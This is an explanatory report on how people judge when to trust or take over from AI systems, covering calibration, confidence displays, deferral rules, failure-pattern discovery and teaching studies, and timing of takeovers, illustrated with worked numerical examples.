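Showing the route made people less likely to accept a wrong exit on large mazes, which were hard to solve alone, but made no clear difference on small and medium ones. A route written in words ("left, up, right") did not help, presumably because it was tedious to follow. In a small follow-up, the route changed colour after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw this accepted a wrong answer.

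People also accepted fewer wrong answers when each correct maze earned them 50 cents than when it earned 1 cent. The acceptance rule predicts this when people can check answers, since a check is worth more when more depends on the answer.

These results support the argument about effort, but the mazes were unusually favourable to explanations. Every wrong answer came with a flaw that anyone who followed the route would find. By contrast, highlighted words in a beer review can't prove that the reviewer liked the beer. In ordinary work, the nearest equivalents to the maze explanations are those a user can test, such as a quotation from a document open on the screen or a calculation with every step written out.

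Easy checks may not be enough either. In Rismani and colleagues' experiment, the assistant made ordinary grammar or spelling mistakes, and every participant noticed that it did. Some mistakes still ended up in the finished letters, perhaps because the writers were thinking about what a suggestion said and not how it was spelled.

### Calibration and telling answers apart

A confidence score takes less effort to use than an explanation. A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that answers given with 80 per cent confidence are right 80 per cent of the time. Researchers often measure departures from this with the expected calibration error:

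ECE = Σ (n_b/N) × |conf_b − acc_b|

To measure calibration error, researchers sort N answers into bands by stated confidence. Band b contains n_b answers, with average confidence conf_b and accuracy acc_b. A perfectly calibrated model has an error of zero.

A calibrated score can still be useless for finding errors. Suppose three models each answer the same 1,000 questions and get 800 right. Models B and C are each right on 95 per cent of one group of 700 questions and 45 per cent of the other 300. The user has a 75 per cent chance of getting any question right, takes the model's stated confidence literally and answers alone whenever that confidence is below 75 per cent.

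| Model | Stated confidence | Calibration error | Area under the ROC curve | Team's right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% on everything | 0 | 0.50 | 800 |
| B | 95% on the 700, 45% on the 300 | 0 | 0.83 | 890 |
| C | 99% on the 700, 90% on the 300 | 0.16 | 0.83 | 800 |

The area under the ROC curve here measures how well stated confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones, and 0.50 is no better than guessing. Model A is perfectly calibrated, but its stated confidence gives the user no reason to treat any question differently from the others.

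Model C separates its more reliable answers from its less reliable ones as well as model B does, but its stated confidence is too high. A user who believes the scores accepts every answer, while one who has noticed that model C is wrong more than half the time when it states 90 per cent confidence can take over those 300 questions and reach 890, as with model B. Learning how often the model is wrong at a given score is much easier than learning an error boundary with several features, but it still takes experience with the model's mistakes.

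Even model B makes 35 errors at 95 per cent confidence. Users can't catch these errors from the score, but they could if they knew that all of them involved, for example, patients who don't take their tablets.

### What users think a language model knows

Many chatbots don't display a confidence score, so users must judge from the wording of an answer how likely it is to be right. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared those judgements with the models' internal confidence. For multiple-choice questions, this was the probability that GPT-3.5 or PaLM 2 gave to its chosen answer. For trivia questions, it was the probability that a small version of GPT-4o gave to "true" when asked whether its own answer was true.

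The study had 301 participants in all. Those in the first experiment saw each question with the model's answer and explanation, and estimated the chance that the answer was right. The table gives the area under the ROC curve for both.

| Model and questions | Model's internal confidence | People's estimates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.60 |
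| GPT-4o, trivia | 0.78 | 0.59 |

People were only a little better than chance at telling when the models were right, while the models contained information that would have separated right and wrong answers much better. Steyvers and colleagues call this difference a discrimination gap.

They also found a calibration gap, mainly because people thought the models were right more often than they were. Part of the gap may arise because the researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure, so GPT-3.5 got only 55 per cent of its set right. Participants had no reason to expect such hard questions. This would affect people's average estimate more than their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

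Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at spotting errors. The area under the curve was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for answers with no explanation, only a statement such as "I am somewhat sure that the answer is [A]."

In a second experiment, the researchers had the models write explanations that expressed low, medium or high confidence, regardless of their internal confidence. People's estimates followed the wording. When the researchers kept only the judgements where the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence, both gaps narrowed. A model that said "I am not sure" when its internal confidence was low would therefore give users a better idea of when it was wrong.

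Participants also chose their own answers to the multiple-choice questions, and they were no more accurate when the wording matched the model's confidence. Across the experiments, they chose the model's answer 82 per cent of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33 per cent of the time, while the model was right on 39 per cent of the same questions.

Those questions were harder than average for the models, which were right about half the time overall. Participants therefore had some sense of which answers to doubt, but they had no better answers of their own. The argument for learning an AI's errors also requires the person to do better than the AI in the cases they recognise, and participants did not. A warning would have been more useful to someone who could look up the answer or ask an expert.

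### Admitting ignorance

A model can also signal a likely error by declining to answer. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, measures this with AA-Omniscience, a set of difficult factual questions. Its "hallucination rate" covers only the questions a model didn't answer correctly, and is the share of them where the model gave a wrong answer instead of admitting that it didn't know.

Rates vary widely between models. On Artificial Analysis's results page in late 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort and Gemini 4 Argon at high effort had the lowest rates, both 4 per cent. The firm's November 2026 post, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, reported 59 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. The effort setting may also matter, since an October post, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, reported 11 per cent for Carbon at high effort.

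Suppose two models each know the answers to 70 of 100 questions. One guesses on 4 per cent of the other 30, giving about one wrong answer, while the other guesses on 59 per cent, giving about 18. When the first model answers, it is right 98 per cent of the time, so its user can accept its answers and look up the questions it doesn't answer. The second is right only 80 per cent of the time when it answers, so its user has much more reason to know which subjects it is weak in.

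A low hallucination rate doesn't by itself mean a model's answers are reliable, because the rate leaves out how much the model knows. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), the paper that introduced the test, gives accuracy and hallucination rates for three models of that time. The other columns follow from those figures.

| Model | Right | Hallucination rate | Wrong | Declined | Share of its answers that were right |
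|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 39% | 64% | 39% | 22% | 50% |
| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 81% | 49% | 12% | 44% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 26% | 22% | 62% | 42% |

Haiku guessed far less often than the others when it didn't know, but users had slightly less reason to believe the answers it did give. The hallucination rate measures what a model does with questions it can't answer. Someone deciding whether to accept an answer needs the figure in the last column, preferably for the subject they asked about.

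Accuracy has risen a great deal since then, and Claude Fable 5.2 now leads with 79 per cent. Even if it answered 59 per cent of the remaining questions wrongly and declined the rest, about 86 per cent of the answers it gave would be right.

### An AI that reports its weak areas

In *Beyond Predictions*, Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025) built an AI that could show users how accurate it had been on similar cases. The main model used facts such as age, education and type of work to predict whether a person in California earned more than $80,000 a year, and was right 80 per cent of the time. The researchers then trained a decision tree to predict when the main model would be wrong. The tree sorted people into groups and recorded how often the main model was right about each group.

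The tree described the error boundary, but participants never saw it because Behzad and colleagues thought the full tree, with 517 nodes, would overwhelm them. Participants saw only an accuracy figure for each case, such as "AI Accuracy for similar individuals: 82.5%". They could use this figure without learning which kinds of people the AI got wrong.

The 272 participants each did ten practice cases and then 40 that counted, and found out the right answer every time.

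| What participants saw | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% |
| The AI's prediction | 79.0% |
| Prediction, and a statement that the AI is right 80% of the time | 79.6% |
| Prediction and the AI's confidence | 82.5% |
| Prediction, overall accuracy and accuracy on similar people | 81.5% |

Only the last two groups did significantly better than people working alone. Following the AI every time would have given 80 per cent accuracy, so on average these groups also did slightly better than the AI. The overall accuracy figure helped much less, as expected, because it was the same for every case.

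The AI was wrong about eight of the 40 people. The researchers chose the cases so that the AI's confidence and its accuracy on similar cases were below 80 per cent for four of these errors and misleadingly high for the other four. Compared with people who saw only the prediction, those who saw the AI's confidence had about 39 per cent lower odds of accepting an error when the confidence was low, but 2.8 times the odds when it was high. For people who saw the accuracy on similar cases, the odds were 45 per cent lower when that accuracy was low and 1.9 times as large when it was high.

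Behzad and colleagues conclude that showing people a figure for the AI's awareness of its weak areas helped them adjust their trust slightly better than showing its confidence did. But the differences between the two groups were not statistically significant, and the confidence group had the higher average score. The experiment is better evidence that people use either figure and are misled when it is wrong. Users with their own knowledge of the AI's errors could have used it to question a high figure.

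### Combining a probability with one's own judgement

Experts can also misuse a probability by combining it badly with what they already know. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which professional radiologists received AI predictions, further patient information, or both. The further information improved their performance, but on average the AI predictions did not. A version dated August 2026 reports the same results.

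In the study, radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight and wrongly treated them as independent of their own reading of the image.

Suppose a patient has a 50 per cent chance of having a disease before anyone looks at the X-ray. A radiologist sees a shadow that raises the probability to 80 per cent, or odds of four to one. The AI's prediction also favours the disease by four to one. If the two pieces of evidence were independent, the radiologist could multiply the odds to get 16 to one, or 94 per cent. But if the AI's prediction is based on the same shadow, the probability is still 80 per cent, because multiplying the odds would count the shadow twice.

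Giving the AI too little weight matters most when it disagrees with the radiologist. Suppose the radiologist's evidence favours disease by four to one, while the AI has separate evidence that favours no disease by nine to one. The combined odds of disease are four to nine, so the probability of disease is 31 per cent. A radiologist who treats the AI's evidence as three to one will put the probability at 57 per cent and stick to the less likely diagnosis.

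A perfectly calibrated AI wouldn't prevent either mistake. Radiologists also need to know how much the AI's evidence overlaps with their own, which partly means knowing when they and the AI make the same errors. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists can correct these mistakes, it is usually best to give each case either to a human alone or to the AI alone, and rarely to a human who sees the AI's prediction.

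### Letting software assign the cases

Learning to defer is a way of training software to make that choice. The software has a model that answers cases and a rule that passes some of them to a person. Let s(x) be 1 if the rule sends case x to the person and 0 if the model answers it. Let y be the right answer, h(x) the model's answer and z the person's. In its simplest form, training looks for the model and the rule that minimise the average of

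[1 − s(x)] × [h(x) ≠ y] + s(x) × ([z ≠ y] + c)

A bracket containing ≠ equals 1 if the answer is wrong and 0 if it is right. The term c is the value of the person's time per case, measured in wrong answers, so c = 0.1 means ten cases of the person's time are worth as much as avoiding one error. Because this error count jumps between 0 and 1, developers in practice train with a smoother loss.

Under the acceptance rule, the software should send a case to the person when the person's chance of being right exceeds the model's by more than c.

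The software therefore needs information about where the person errs as well as where the model does. Suppose that 1,000 cases fall into three groups and that the person's time costs nothing.

| Group | Cases | Model right | Person right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 700 | 95% | 80% |
| Hard for the model only | 200 | 60% | 85% |
| Hard for both | 100 | 60% | 40% |

The model alone gets 845 cases right, and the person alone gets 770. A rule that passes on every case where the model's confidence is low sends the person both hard groups, and the team gets 875 right. Adding the person's average accuracy of 77 per cent to the rule wouldn't change that, because this average is above the model's 60 per cent accuracy in both groups. A rule that uses the person's accuracy in each group leaves the model the 100 cases that are hard for both the model and the person, and the team gets 895 right.

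A rule fitted to one person can fail with another. If a colleague who is right on only 50 per cent of the second group takes over, the same rule gives 825 right answers, 20 fewer than the model would get alone. The software could fit a rule to each person, but it would need many of their past decisions, with the right answers. If someone got 60 per cent of 25 cases right, the standard error of that figure is about 10 percentage points. Once the rule is in use, the person stops deciding the cases that go to the model, so the software gets no data on whether the person has improved at those cases.

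The software must predict the model's errors too, which can be difficult. Behzad and colleagues' decision tree correctly classified 66 per cent of an equal mix of the income model's errors and right answers. Suppose it recognises both equally well, and the income model makes 200 errors in 1,000 cases. The tree would then flag 132 of the errors along with 272 right answers. If people took over all 404 flagged cases and got 78 per cent of them right, as the control group did, the team would get about 843 right instead of the model's 800. That gain is worthwhile, but people would have to handle 40 per cent of the cases.

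Few experiments have tested how well deferral works with real people, since hardly any of those that Vaccaro and colleagues analysed divided the work in advance. The case for deferral is strongest when someone uses a model too rarely to learn its errors, because the software can learn them from thousands of earlier cases and the user only has to handle the cases passed to them.

Such a user loses the chance to correct the software with information it doesn't have. The rule can use only what is in the record. If a patient has stopped taking her tablets and nobody has recorded this, the software may give her case to the readmission model, and the doctor who knows about the tablets will never see it. Agarwal and colleagues found that information about the patient was what improved radiologists' performance, so this loss could be serious. A hospital could let doctors reclaim cases, but they would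 have to know when the model was likely to be wrong.

A user who sees only the deferred cases also can't notice when the model gets worse at the others. Suppose an update reduces its accuracy on the 700 routine cases from 95 to 75 per cent. It now gets 140 fewer of them right, and the person, who gets 80 per cent right, would do better. But the old rule keeps sending those cases to the model until someone checks its answers and retrains the rule.

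## Finding failure patterns and teaching them to users

Players of the Marvin game discovered the AI's errors by losing money on them. A developer with thousands of a model's answers, each marked right or wrong, could instead look for failure patterns and give users a list of them. A failure pattern describes a group of cases on which the model often errs, in words a user can apply, such as "young patients with low blood pressure."

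### Sorting errors with a decision tree

When every case has named features, a decision tree can find failure patterns by repeatedly dividing the cases into smaller groups. PERFEX, the method of Walraven and colleagues, works like this:

1. Try every possible division of the cases by a single feature, such as trips of up to 30 minutes and longer ones.
2. Calculate the model's accuracy on each side.
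3. Keep the division with the largest difference in accuracy, as long as both sides contain enough cases.
4. Repeat within each part until the parts become too small or the tree reaches a set depth.

Each path through the finished tree describes a group of cases. The method can also use measures other than accuracy. In a case study of 40,266 trips in the Netherlands, a model correctly predicted how people had travelled 91 per cent of the time. PERFEX picked out 4,163 trips that would take over half an hour and cost more than 74 cents by public transport, but would take no more than about half an hour by bicycle. For the trips in this group that people had made by public transport, the model's prediction was right only 7 per cent of the time.

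A model's accuracy on a small group of cases can look low by chance. Estimating accuracy with a 95 per cent confidence interval at most 10 percentage points wide takes about 384 cases (1.96²/0.1²). In most of their tests, Walraven and colleagues accepted groups of 100, for which the interval can be almost 20 points wide. When they checked the groups against new cases, accuracy differed from the first estimate by an average of 1 to 10 points, depending on the dataset and model.

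Nushi, Kamar and Horvitz (2018), in *Towards Accountable AI*, studied a system that writes captions for photographs. Photographs don't come with a list of features, so they paid people to list the objects and activities that a caption should mention. They grouped the photographs by topic, such as snowboarding or kitchens, and fitted a separate tree to each group. They also fitted trees to the system's internal workings. In one branch, the system fails 95 per cent of the time when its object detector has a precision below 0.8 and people find fewer than five of its candidate captions satisfactory.

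An engineer can use that description, but someone reading a caption can't, because they can't see the detector's precision or the other captions. Users need patterns in things they can see. *Towards Automated Error Analysis* (2022) has an example from a system that answers questions about pictures. If the question starts with "How many" and the system's answer is greater than 2, the answer is probably wrong.

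### Clustering cases and describing the clusters

Another approach uses embeddings, lists of numbers computed so that similar texts or images get similar numbers. *Domino* (2022) clusters cases by their embeddings and by whether the model got them wrong, then generates a description of each cluster.

*Where Does My Model Underperform?* (Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues, 2023) tested whether such clusters help people find a model's real weaknesses. In the study, 15 people saw groups of images from Domino, from a similar method and from a random sample of errors, and described where the model did badly. The researchers then found new images that fitted each of the 180 descriptions and measured the model's accuracy on them. People were right more often with the clusters than with random errors. But a description that fitted more of the images in a cluster was no more likely to be right, and people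 often described the same cluster differently.

A cluster of errors can mislead because it leaves out the model's successes. Suppose a model missed 20 stop signs, 15 of them in snow, but detected another 500 in snow. Someone who saw only the errors might conclude that the model fails in snow, even though it detected about 97 per cent of the stop signs there.

Comparing cases inside and outside a cluster can improve the cluster's description. *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (Mozannar, Lee and colleagues, 2023) presents IntegrAI, a method in which a language model describes a cluster based on 15 cases inside it and five outside it. Software then looks for the outside case that fits the description best and the inside case that fits it worst, and the language model rewrites the description using these cases too. In one example, the first description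 of a cluster of empty highways at night didn't mention that they were empty. The description improved after the software added a busy city street at night from outside the cluster. Without outside cases, the language model described a set of photographs containing apples as "fruit".

A simpler method is to give a language model the wrong answers and ask what they have in common. *TRUE* (2026) adds a way to test the result. A language model compares each wrong solution with a correct one, finds where they diverge and describes the apparent difficulty. *TRUE* then adds that difficulty to problems the tested model had solved and removes it from problems the model had failed, to measure how much the difficulty contributes to the errors.

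### Coverage and error ratio

*Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues, 2025) proposes two measures for deciding whether a pattern is worth teaching. Let G be the set of cases that fit the pattern, D_w the set of all cases the model got wrong, and D_c the set of those it got right. Vertical bars mean the number of cases in a set.

coverage(G) = |G ∩ D_w| / |D_w|

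error ratio(G) = |G ∩ D_w| / |G ∩ D_c|

Coverage is the share of the model's errors that fit the pattern. The error ratio is the number of wrong answers for each right one within the group. In the earlier example of an AI that got 900 of 1,000 cases right, 80 of its 100 errors were among 120 recognizable cases. The table compares that group with a broader and a narrower one.

| Group | Wrong | Right | Coverage | Error ratio |
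|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 cases | 100 | 900 | 100% | 0.11 |
| The 120 recognizable cases | 80 | 40 | 80% | 2 |
| Ten of those 120 | 9 | 1 | 9% | 9 |

The broadest group covers every error but doesn't help a user tell cases apart. The narrowest has the highest error ratio but leaves out 91 errors. The group of 120 does reasonably well on both coverage and error ratio.

Stringham and colleagues count a group as worth teaching if its error ratio is at least 0.5, though they say the right cutoff depends on the application. A model with an error ratio of r is right in 1/(1 + r) of the group's cases, so a ratio of 0.5 means it is right two-thirds of the time. Under the acceptance rule, this cutoff suits a user who should take over whenever the AI's chance of being right is below two-thirds. A user with a threshold of 90 per cent would need to know about every group with an error ratio above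 0.11.

### Teaching with worked examples

In *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2021) taught people by having them work through examples. People answered questions about short Wikipedia passages with a simulated AI that was always right on some topics and always wrong on others. An algorithm chose nine examples on the assumption that people treat a new case like the most similar example they remember.

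For each example, participants answered the question and then saw the right answer and the AI's. They also saw two contrasting examples and a list of words typical of the topic, and wrote down a rule about when to use the AI. They could consult their rules during the test. On each of the 15 test questions, they either answered themselves or let the AI answer, without seeing its answer first. The AI was right on seven of the 15.

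The researchers assigned 50 people to this training and 50 to an untrained group. Scores measured how closely the words of each answer matched the right one, from 0 to 100. The trained group averaged 58.2 and the untrained group 57.6, so training made no clear difference overall, although the untrained group had the advantage of seeing the AI's answers during the test.

Half of the trained participants wrote accurate rules, such as that the AI was bad at soccer questions. They averaged 62.8, and the other half averaged 53.5. This suggests that learning the error boundary helped, but people who write accurate rules may also be better at answering questions. Most of the difference did come from the questions participants answered themselves, on which those who wrote accurate rules scored 74 and the others 61.

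Participants who wrote accurate rules for when the AI fails scored only 53 on the questions they left to it, and the others scored 50. Leaving questions to the AI at random would have given about 47, while following accurate rules would have given close to 100. Many participants therefore identified where the AI failed but still relied on it for those questions.

### Labels on the difficult cases

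Cabrera and colleagues wrote the failure patterns themselves, calling them "behaviour descriptions", and showed each one to participants when it applied. The study had 225 participants, 25 for each combination of task and condition. There were three tasks: spotting fake hotel reviews, classifying satellite images and identifying birds. One condition had no AI, one showed the AI's answer and one showed both the answer and the behaviour descriptions.

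Each person judged 30 items. The simulated AI was right on 19 of 20 ordinary items, two of five in one weak group and one of five in another. That made it 73 per cent accurate, although participants had heard that it was 90 per cent accurate overall. For reviews, the weak groups were reviews with fewer than 50 words and reviews with more than three exclamation marks. Items in the weak groups had a label showing how accurate the AI was for that type.

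People who saw the labels were about 14 percentage points more accurate on reviews and 8 points more accurate on birds than people without the AI. The difference on satellite images was not significant, perhaps because people were already right about 90 per cent of the time on their own. But people who saw the labels were not significantly more accurate overall, on any of the tasks, than people who saw only the AI's answer.

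The labels most clearly helped people with two similar species of woodpecker. People who saw only the AI's answer did worse on these species than people without the AI, and adding the labels removed that disadvantage.

On the weak groups of reviews, the labels made no significant difference. Cabrera and colleagues suggest that participants didn't know what to do when the AI was probably wrong. But a review could only be genuine or fake, so they could have chosen the opposite of the AI's answer. Doing so on the ten labelled reviews would have got seven right, and accepting the AI's answers on the other 20 would have got 19 right, for an overall accuracy of 87 per cent. People who saw the labels were less accurate than the AI alone, which got 73 per cent right.

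Because of the labels, participants didn't have to remember the patterns or recognize the cases. The experiment therefore tests whether people can use failure patterns, but not whether they can learn them.

### Traffic lights and exam questions

In 2023, Mozannar and colleagues automated both finding the patterns and teaching them. They first recorded how people used the AI without training, then looked for groups of cases where changing whether people relied on the AI would most improve the results. In each lesson, participants tried an example, found out whether they and the AI were right, and then read a description of the group with advice on whether to use the AI. Participants later repeated the lessons they had got wrong.

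On one task, people looked for traffic lights in blurred photographs taken from a car. On the other, they answered multiple-choice exam questions with GPT-3.5. The traffic-light study had about 50 people in each condition.

| Condition | Traffic lights | Exam questions |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 79.0% | 72.9% |
| Person alone | 78.5% | 52.8% |
| Person with AI, no lessons | 77.2% | 75.0% |
| Person with AI, after lessons | 82.6% | 74.4% |
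| Person with AI, advice on each case but no lessons | 81.4% | 69.8% |
| Person with AI, lessons and advice on each case | 79.9% | 73.7% |

Lessons raised accuracy on traffic lights by 5.4 points (p = 0.042 after correction for multiple tests) but made no difference on exam questions. Showing advice on each case didn't significantly improve accuracy on either task.

The traffic-light result is encouraging, but the descriptions may not have caused all of the improvement. Another group, who practised on examples from Domino's clusters with feedback but no descriptions, reached 80.4 per cent. That is 2.2 points less than the group who had the full lessons (standard error of the difference about 1.9 points).

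Everyone also saw a summary of the AI's accuracy, which was 62 per cent for photographs with one to four traffic lights and 86 per cent for those with none. These two figures were hard to use, because a participant who knew which kind of photograph it was would already have had the answer. The summary also had a "no cars" category, which participants could recognise without having found a traffic light.

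Mozannar and colleagues offer two reasons for the exam result. GPT-3.5 was far more accurate than the participants, and its explanations sometimes expressed uncertainty, which may already have alerted people to errors. The gap in accuracy matters because, under the acceptance rule, someone who is right 53 per cent of the time gains from taking over only when the AI is right less often than that, at an error ratio above about 0.89. Many groups that pass the 0.5 cutoff would fall short of this. People's accuracy will vary by subject, but on average they had little to gain from knowing where GPT-3.5 was weak.

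### Looking for the cause of the failure

Stringham and colleagues re-examined each stage of the process to find out why lessons hadn't helped with exam questions. One possible reason was that GPT-3.5 had no failure patterns worth teaching. To test this, they grouped questions by existing labels, such as exam subject or the skill a school mathematics problem required, and looked for groups with an error ratio of at least 0.5.

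GPT-3.5 had two such groups on the health questions in the exam set, and they covered 37 per cent of its errors. On 4,900 school mathematics problems, it had five, which covered 38 per cent. The more capable GPT-4o had only one on the same problems, covering 11 per cent. In exam mathematics, every subject passed the cutoff for GPT-3.5, so the useful lesson would simply be to distrust it on mathematics.

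The researchers then tested whether automatic methods could find these known patterns. A language model scored how well the generated descriptions matched each pattern, from 1 for no match to 5 for a perfect match. Its scores agreed closely with a person's. The number of known patterns is in brackets.

| Method | GPT-4o, school maths (1) | GPT-3.5, school maths (5) | GPT-3.5, exam maths (5) | GPT-3.5, exam health (2) |
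|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask a language model what the errors share | 3.00 | 3.67 | 4.47 | 3.50 |
| Ask it to contrast errors with right answers | 2.67 | 2.40 | 2.93 | 2.83 |
| IntegrAI | 3.00 | 3.13 | 2.40 | 2.67 |

Stringham and colleagues consider a description that scores 4 detailed enough for teaching, while one that scores 3 often leaves out something important. For example, one known pattern was multiplying and dividing with fractions. A description that scored 4 mentioned fractions and whole numbers in multiplication or division. One that scored 2 emphasized addition and subtraction, so a user who learned it would be wary of the wrong problems.

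Simply asking about the errors usually worked best, and IntegrAI, the method from the 2023 study, never scored above 3.25. But the score takes the best match for each known pattern and doesn't penalize false patterns, so a high-scoring method could still teach users to avoid cases the model handles well.

### Getting better at anticipating errors

Stringham and colleagues also suspected that the 2023 study had measured the wrong thing, because someone might learn where GPT-3.5 fails and still be unable to answer those questions. They asked 20 people to say, for each of 20 exam questions, whether they would use the AI, wouldn't use it or were uncertain. Participants then learned the descriptions from the 2023 study and judged the same 20 questions again.

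Scores rose for 18 of the 20 participants, and the average improvement was 0.88 standard deviations (p = 0.0009). People without graduate training in computer science improved by an average of 20 percentage points, and those with it improved by 11. The lessons raised these scores even though they had not raised team accuracy in 2023. Both studies used the same descriptions, so poor descriptions can't fully explain the earlier failure.

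The average hides large differences between subjects.

| Subject | Score before lessons | Score after lessons |
|---|---|---|
| Global facts | 0.13 | 0.87 |
| No lesson applies | 0.00 | 0.63 |
| Sociology | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Elementary mathematics | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| High-school computer science | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Anatomy | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| High-school statistics | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| Machine learning | 0.50 | 0.08 |
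| Moral scenarios | 0.64 | 0.12 |

Participants improved mostly on subjects that the descriptions named, and some of the declines seem to come from applying a description too broadly. They had learned that the AI does well on sociology, and may have thought this applied to moral scenarios. They expected it to fail on moral scenarios 16 times before the lessons and only three times afterwards. They also learned that the AI fails at quantitative calculations, and then trusted it too little on statistics and machine learning. A Marvin player who learns to avoid small circles and then avoids all small shapes makes the same mistake.

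The p-value makes the evidence for an overall benefit look stronger than it is. The study had no control group, so some of the improvement could have come from thinking about the same questions a second time. The participants were doctoral students in language processing and their friends. The researchers recruited them after a pilot with six online workers, only two of whom they trusted to have understood the task. The study also covered only GPT-3.5, an old model that makes many more errors than current ones.

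The score may also partly measure how well people applied the lessons rather than how well they predicted GPT-3.5's errors, because according to a note on the test screen, the right option was the one that followed from the training. For questions that no lesson covered, participants had to recognize that none applied, which they could hardly do before seeing the lessons. If five of the 20 were such questions, as the design suggests, and they counted towards the overall score, they alone raised it by about 16 points, which could be most of the average improvement.

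### Measuring anticipation or team accuracy

Team accuracy is closer to what matters in the end, but it can't show why teaching failed. Suppose an AI is right on 40 of 100 questions in some group, and a person who has learned this answers all 100 themselves and also gets 40 right. Team accuracy hasn't changed, even though the person correctly anticipated the AI's weakness. That knowledge would be valuable if they could pass the questions to an expert who gets 80 right. A test of anticipation would detect the knowledge, but team accuracy wouldn't if the person could only choose between the AI's answer and their own.

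A test of anticipation should measure whether people can predict when the AI will be right, not whether they would use it. Someone who expects to get 30 per cent of a group of questions right should still use an AI that gets 40 per cent right. Stringham and colleagues asked participants whether they would use the AI, so someone who correctly expected GPT-3.5 to struggle but had no better answer could reasonably have chosen it and lost credit.

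The share of predictions that people get right is also a poor score when the AI rarely makes errors. If an AI is right 95 per cent of the time, someone who always predicts success will be right 95 per cent of the time without having learned anything. Researchers can avoid this by reporting separately how many errors people foresaw and how many right answers they doubted.

An experiment that measured both how well people anticipate the model's errors and how accurate the team is could show where teaching fails. If people don't get better at anticipating errors, the patterns or the lessons need improving. If they do get better but still accept the same wrong answers, they aren't acting on what they know, as seems to have happened with the worked examples. If they take over the right cases but team accuracy still doesn't improve, they need help with those cases. Lee similarly recommends measuring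 results, reliance, harm and learning separately, and would include in learning whether people retain what they learned and can apply it to other tasks or versions of the model. The four teaching studies tested people only in the same session.

### When errors become rare

Teaching users about a failure pattern is useful at least until developers fix it, which can be difficult. Cabrera and colleagues cite interviews in which developers said that fixing one problem could cause failures elsewhere, and suitable training data can be expensive or hard to find. However, users may have to learn new patterns when the model changes.

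As models improve, there may be less to teach. Mozannar and colleagues used a simulated AI in their 2021 study partly because a leading question-answering model of the time had only a few small regions of error. One of Walraven and colleagues' models was almost perfect on new cases, which left PERFEX nothing to separate, so they removed most of the model's features to make the task harder. GPT-3.5 had five groups above the cutoff, while GPT-4o had one.

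When a model is rarely wrong, users also have few chances to apply a lesson about where it often fails. If a model is wrong on 1 per cent of cases, the groups on which it is wrong at least a third of the time can make up at most 3 per cent of all cases. A pattern that covers 30 per cent of the errors with an error ratio of 0.5 would include nine cases in 1,000, three wrong and six right. Someone who asked ten questions a day would see one about every 11 days. To measure the model's accuracy on 384 such cases, a developer would need almost 43,000 ordinary cases with marked answers.

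A lower cutoff would keep more patterns, but they would be less useful. For example, most wrong answers in *Humanity's First Exam* involved visual perception, so "the prompt includes a picture" has high coverage, but its error ratio is below 0.08 for the five best models. Users could rely on such a pattern to decide when to make a quick check, but it would rarely justify taking over from the model. It might still be worth teaching where a single error could do great harm.

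Developers can also search for failures instead of waiting for them to appear in use. *ProbeLLM* (2026) searched automatically and found a much broader range of recurring failures in language models than fixed tests did. *Discovering Failure Modes in Vision-Language Models using RL* (2026) trained an AI to ask image questions that models get wrong. The AI found 126 failures, while the best alternative method found 109.

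Because these searches look for errors, they don't show how often a user would encounter them. A developer would need a sample of ordinary cases to estimate coverage and the error ratio. The trained questioner began with simple questions and moved on to more complex ones, and it found some kinds of failure only after it had exploited the basic weaknesses. If developers fix those basic weaknesses first, the patterns that remain may be too complicated for users to remember and apply.

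## Taking over while a task is running

The readmission model gives one answer and does nothing more until the doctor acts. But an automated car keeps driving while the person behind the wheel reads, and an AI agent, a program that carries out a long task by taking actions such as running code or sending messages, keeps working while its user does something else. If the car or the agent goes wrong, the person has to notice, understand the situation and act before it is too late.

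### What time adds to the acceptance rule

The acceptance rule compares the AI's chance of being right with the person's. In a running task, the person also has to be quick enough. A takeover works only if

detection delay + time to regain awareness + time to act < time available

The detection delay is how long the trouble goes unnoticed, and it can take up all the time available to respond. The crew of the Royal Majesty had a whole day to correct the ship's course but never noticed that the navigation system had failed. The time to regain awareness is how long the person needs to find out what is going on. Until then they do the task worse than usual, so their accuracy (q in the acceptance rule) starts low and rises in the seconds or minutes after they start paying attention.

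Interrupting a system that was doing fine also has a cost. Let r be the probability that something is going wrong, s the probability that a takeover now would come in time, H the harm it would prevent and c the cost of a needless interruption. Stepping in now is better than never stepping in when

r × s × H > (1 − r) × c

The person can also wait. Waiting usually makes it clearer whether anything is wrong, but it leaves less time to act.

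Suppose an automated car wobbles in its lane 100 times a year. After five of them, the car will leave the road 12 seconds later unless the driver takes over. The other 95 wobbles are harmless. An accident loses the driver 1,000 points and a needless takeover loses 10. A takeover prevents the accident 95 per cent of the time with 12 seconds left, 80 per cent with eight and 30 per cent with four.

| When the driver takes over | Accidents prevented | Needless takeovers | Points gained |
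|---|---|---|---|
| At once, after every wobble | 4.75 | 95 | 3,800 |
| Four seconds later, in the 20 cases that still look bad | 4 | 15 | 3,850 |
| Eight seconds later, when an alarm sounds | 1.5 | 0 | 1,500 |
| At once, but only in roadworks | 4.75 | 5 | 4,700 |

The alarm in this example is never wrong, but it comes too late to prevent most accidents. The driver in the last row knows that the car loses its lane only in roadworks. Ten of the wobbles happen there, including all five dangerous ones, so that driver can take over early without doing so needlessly 95 times.

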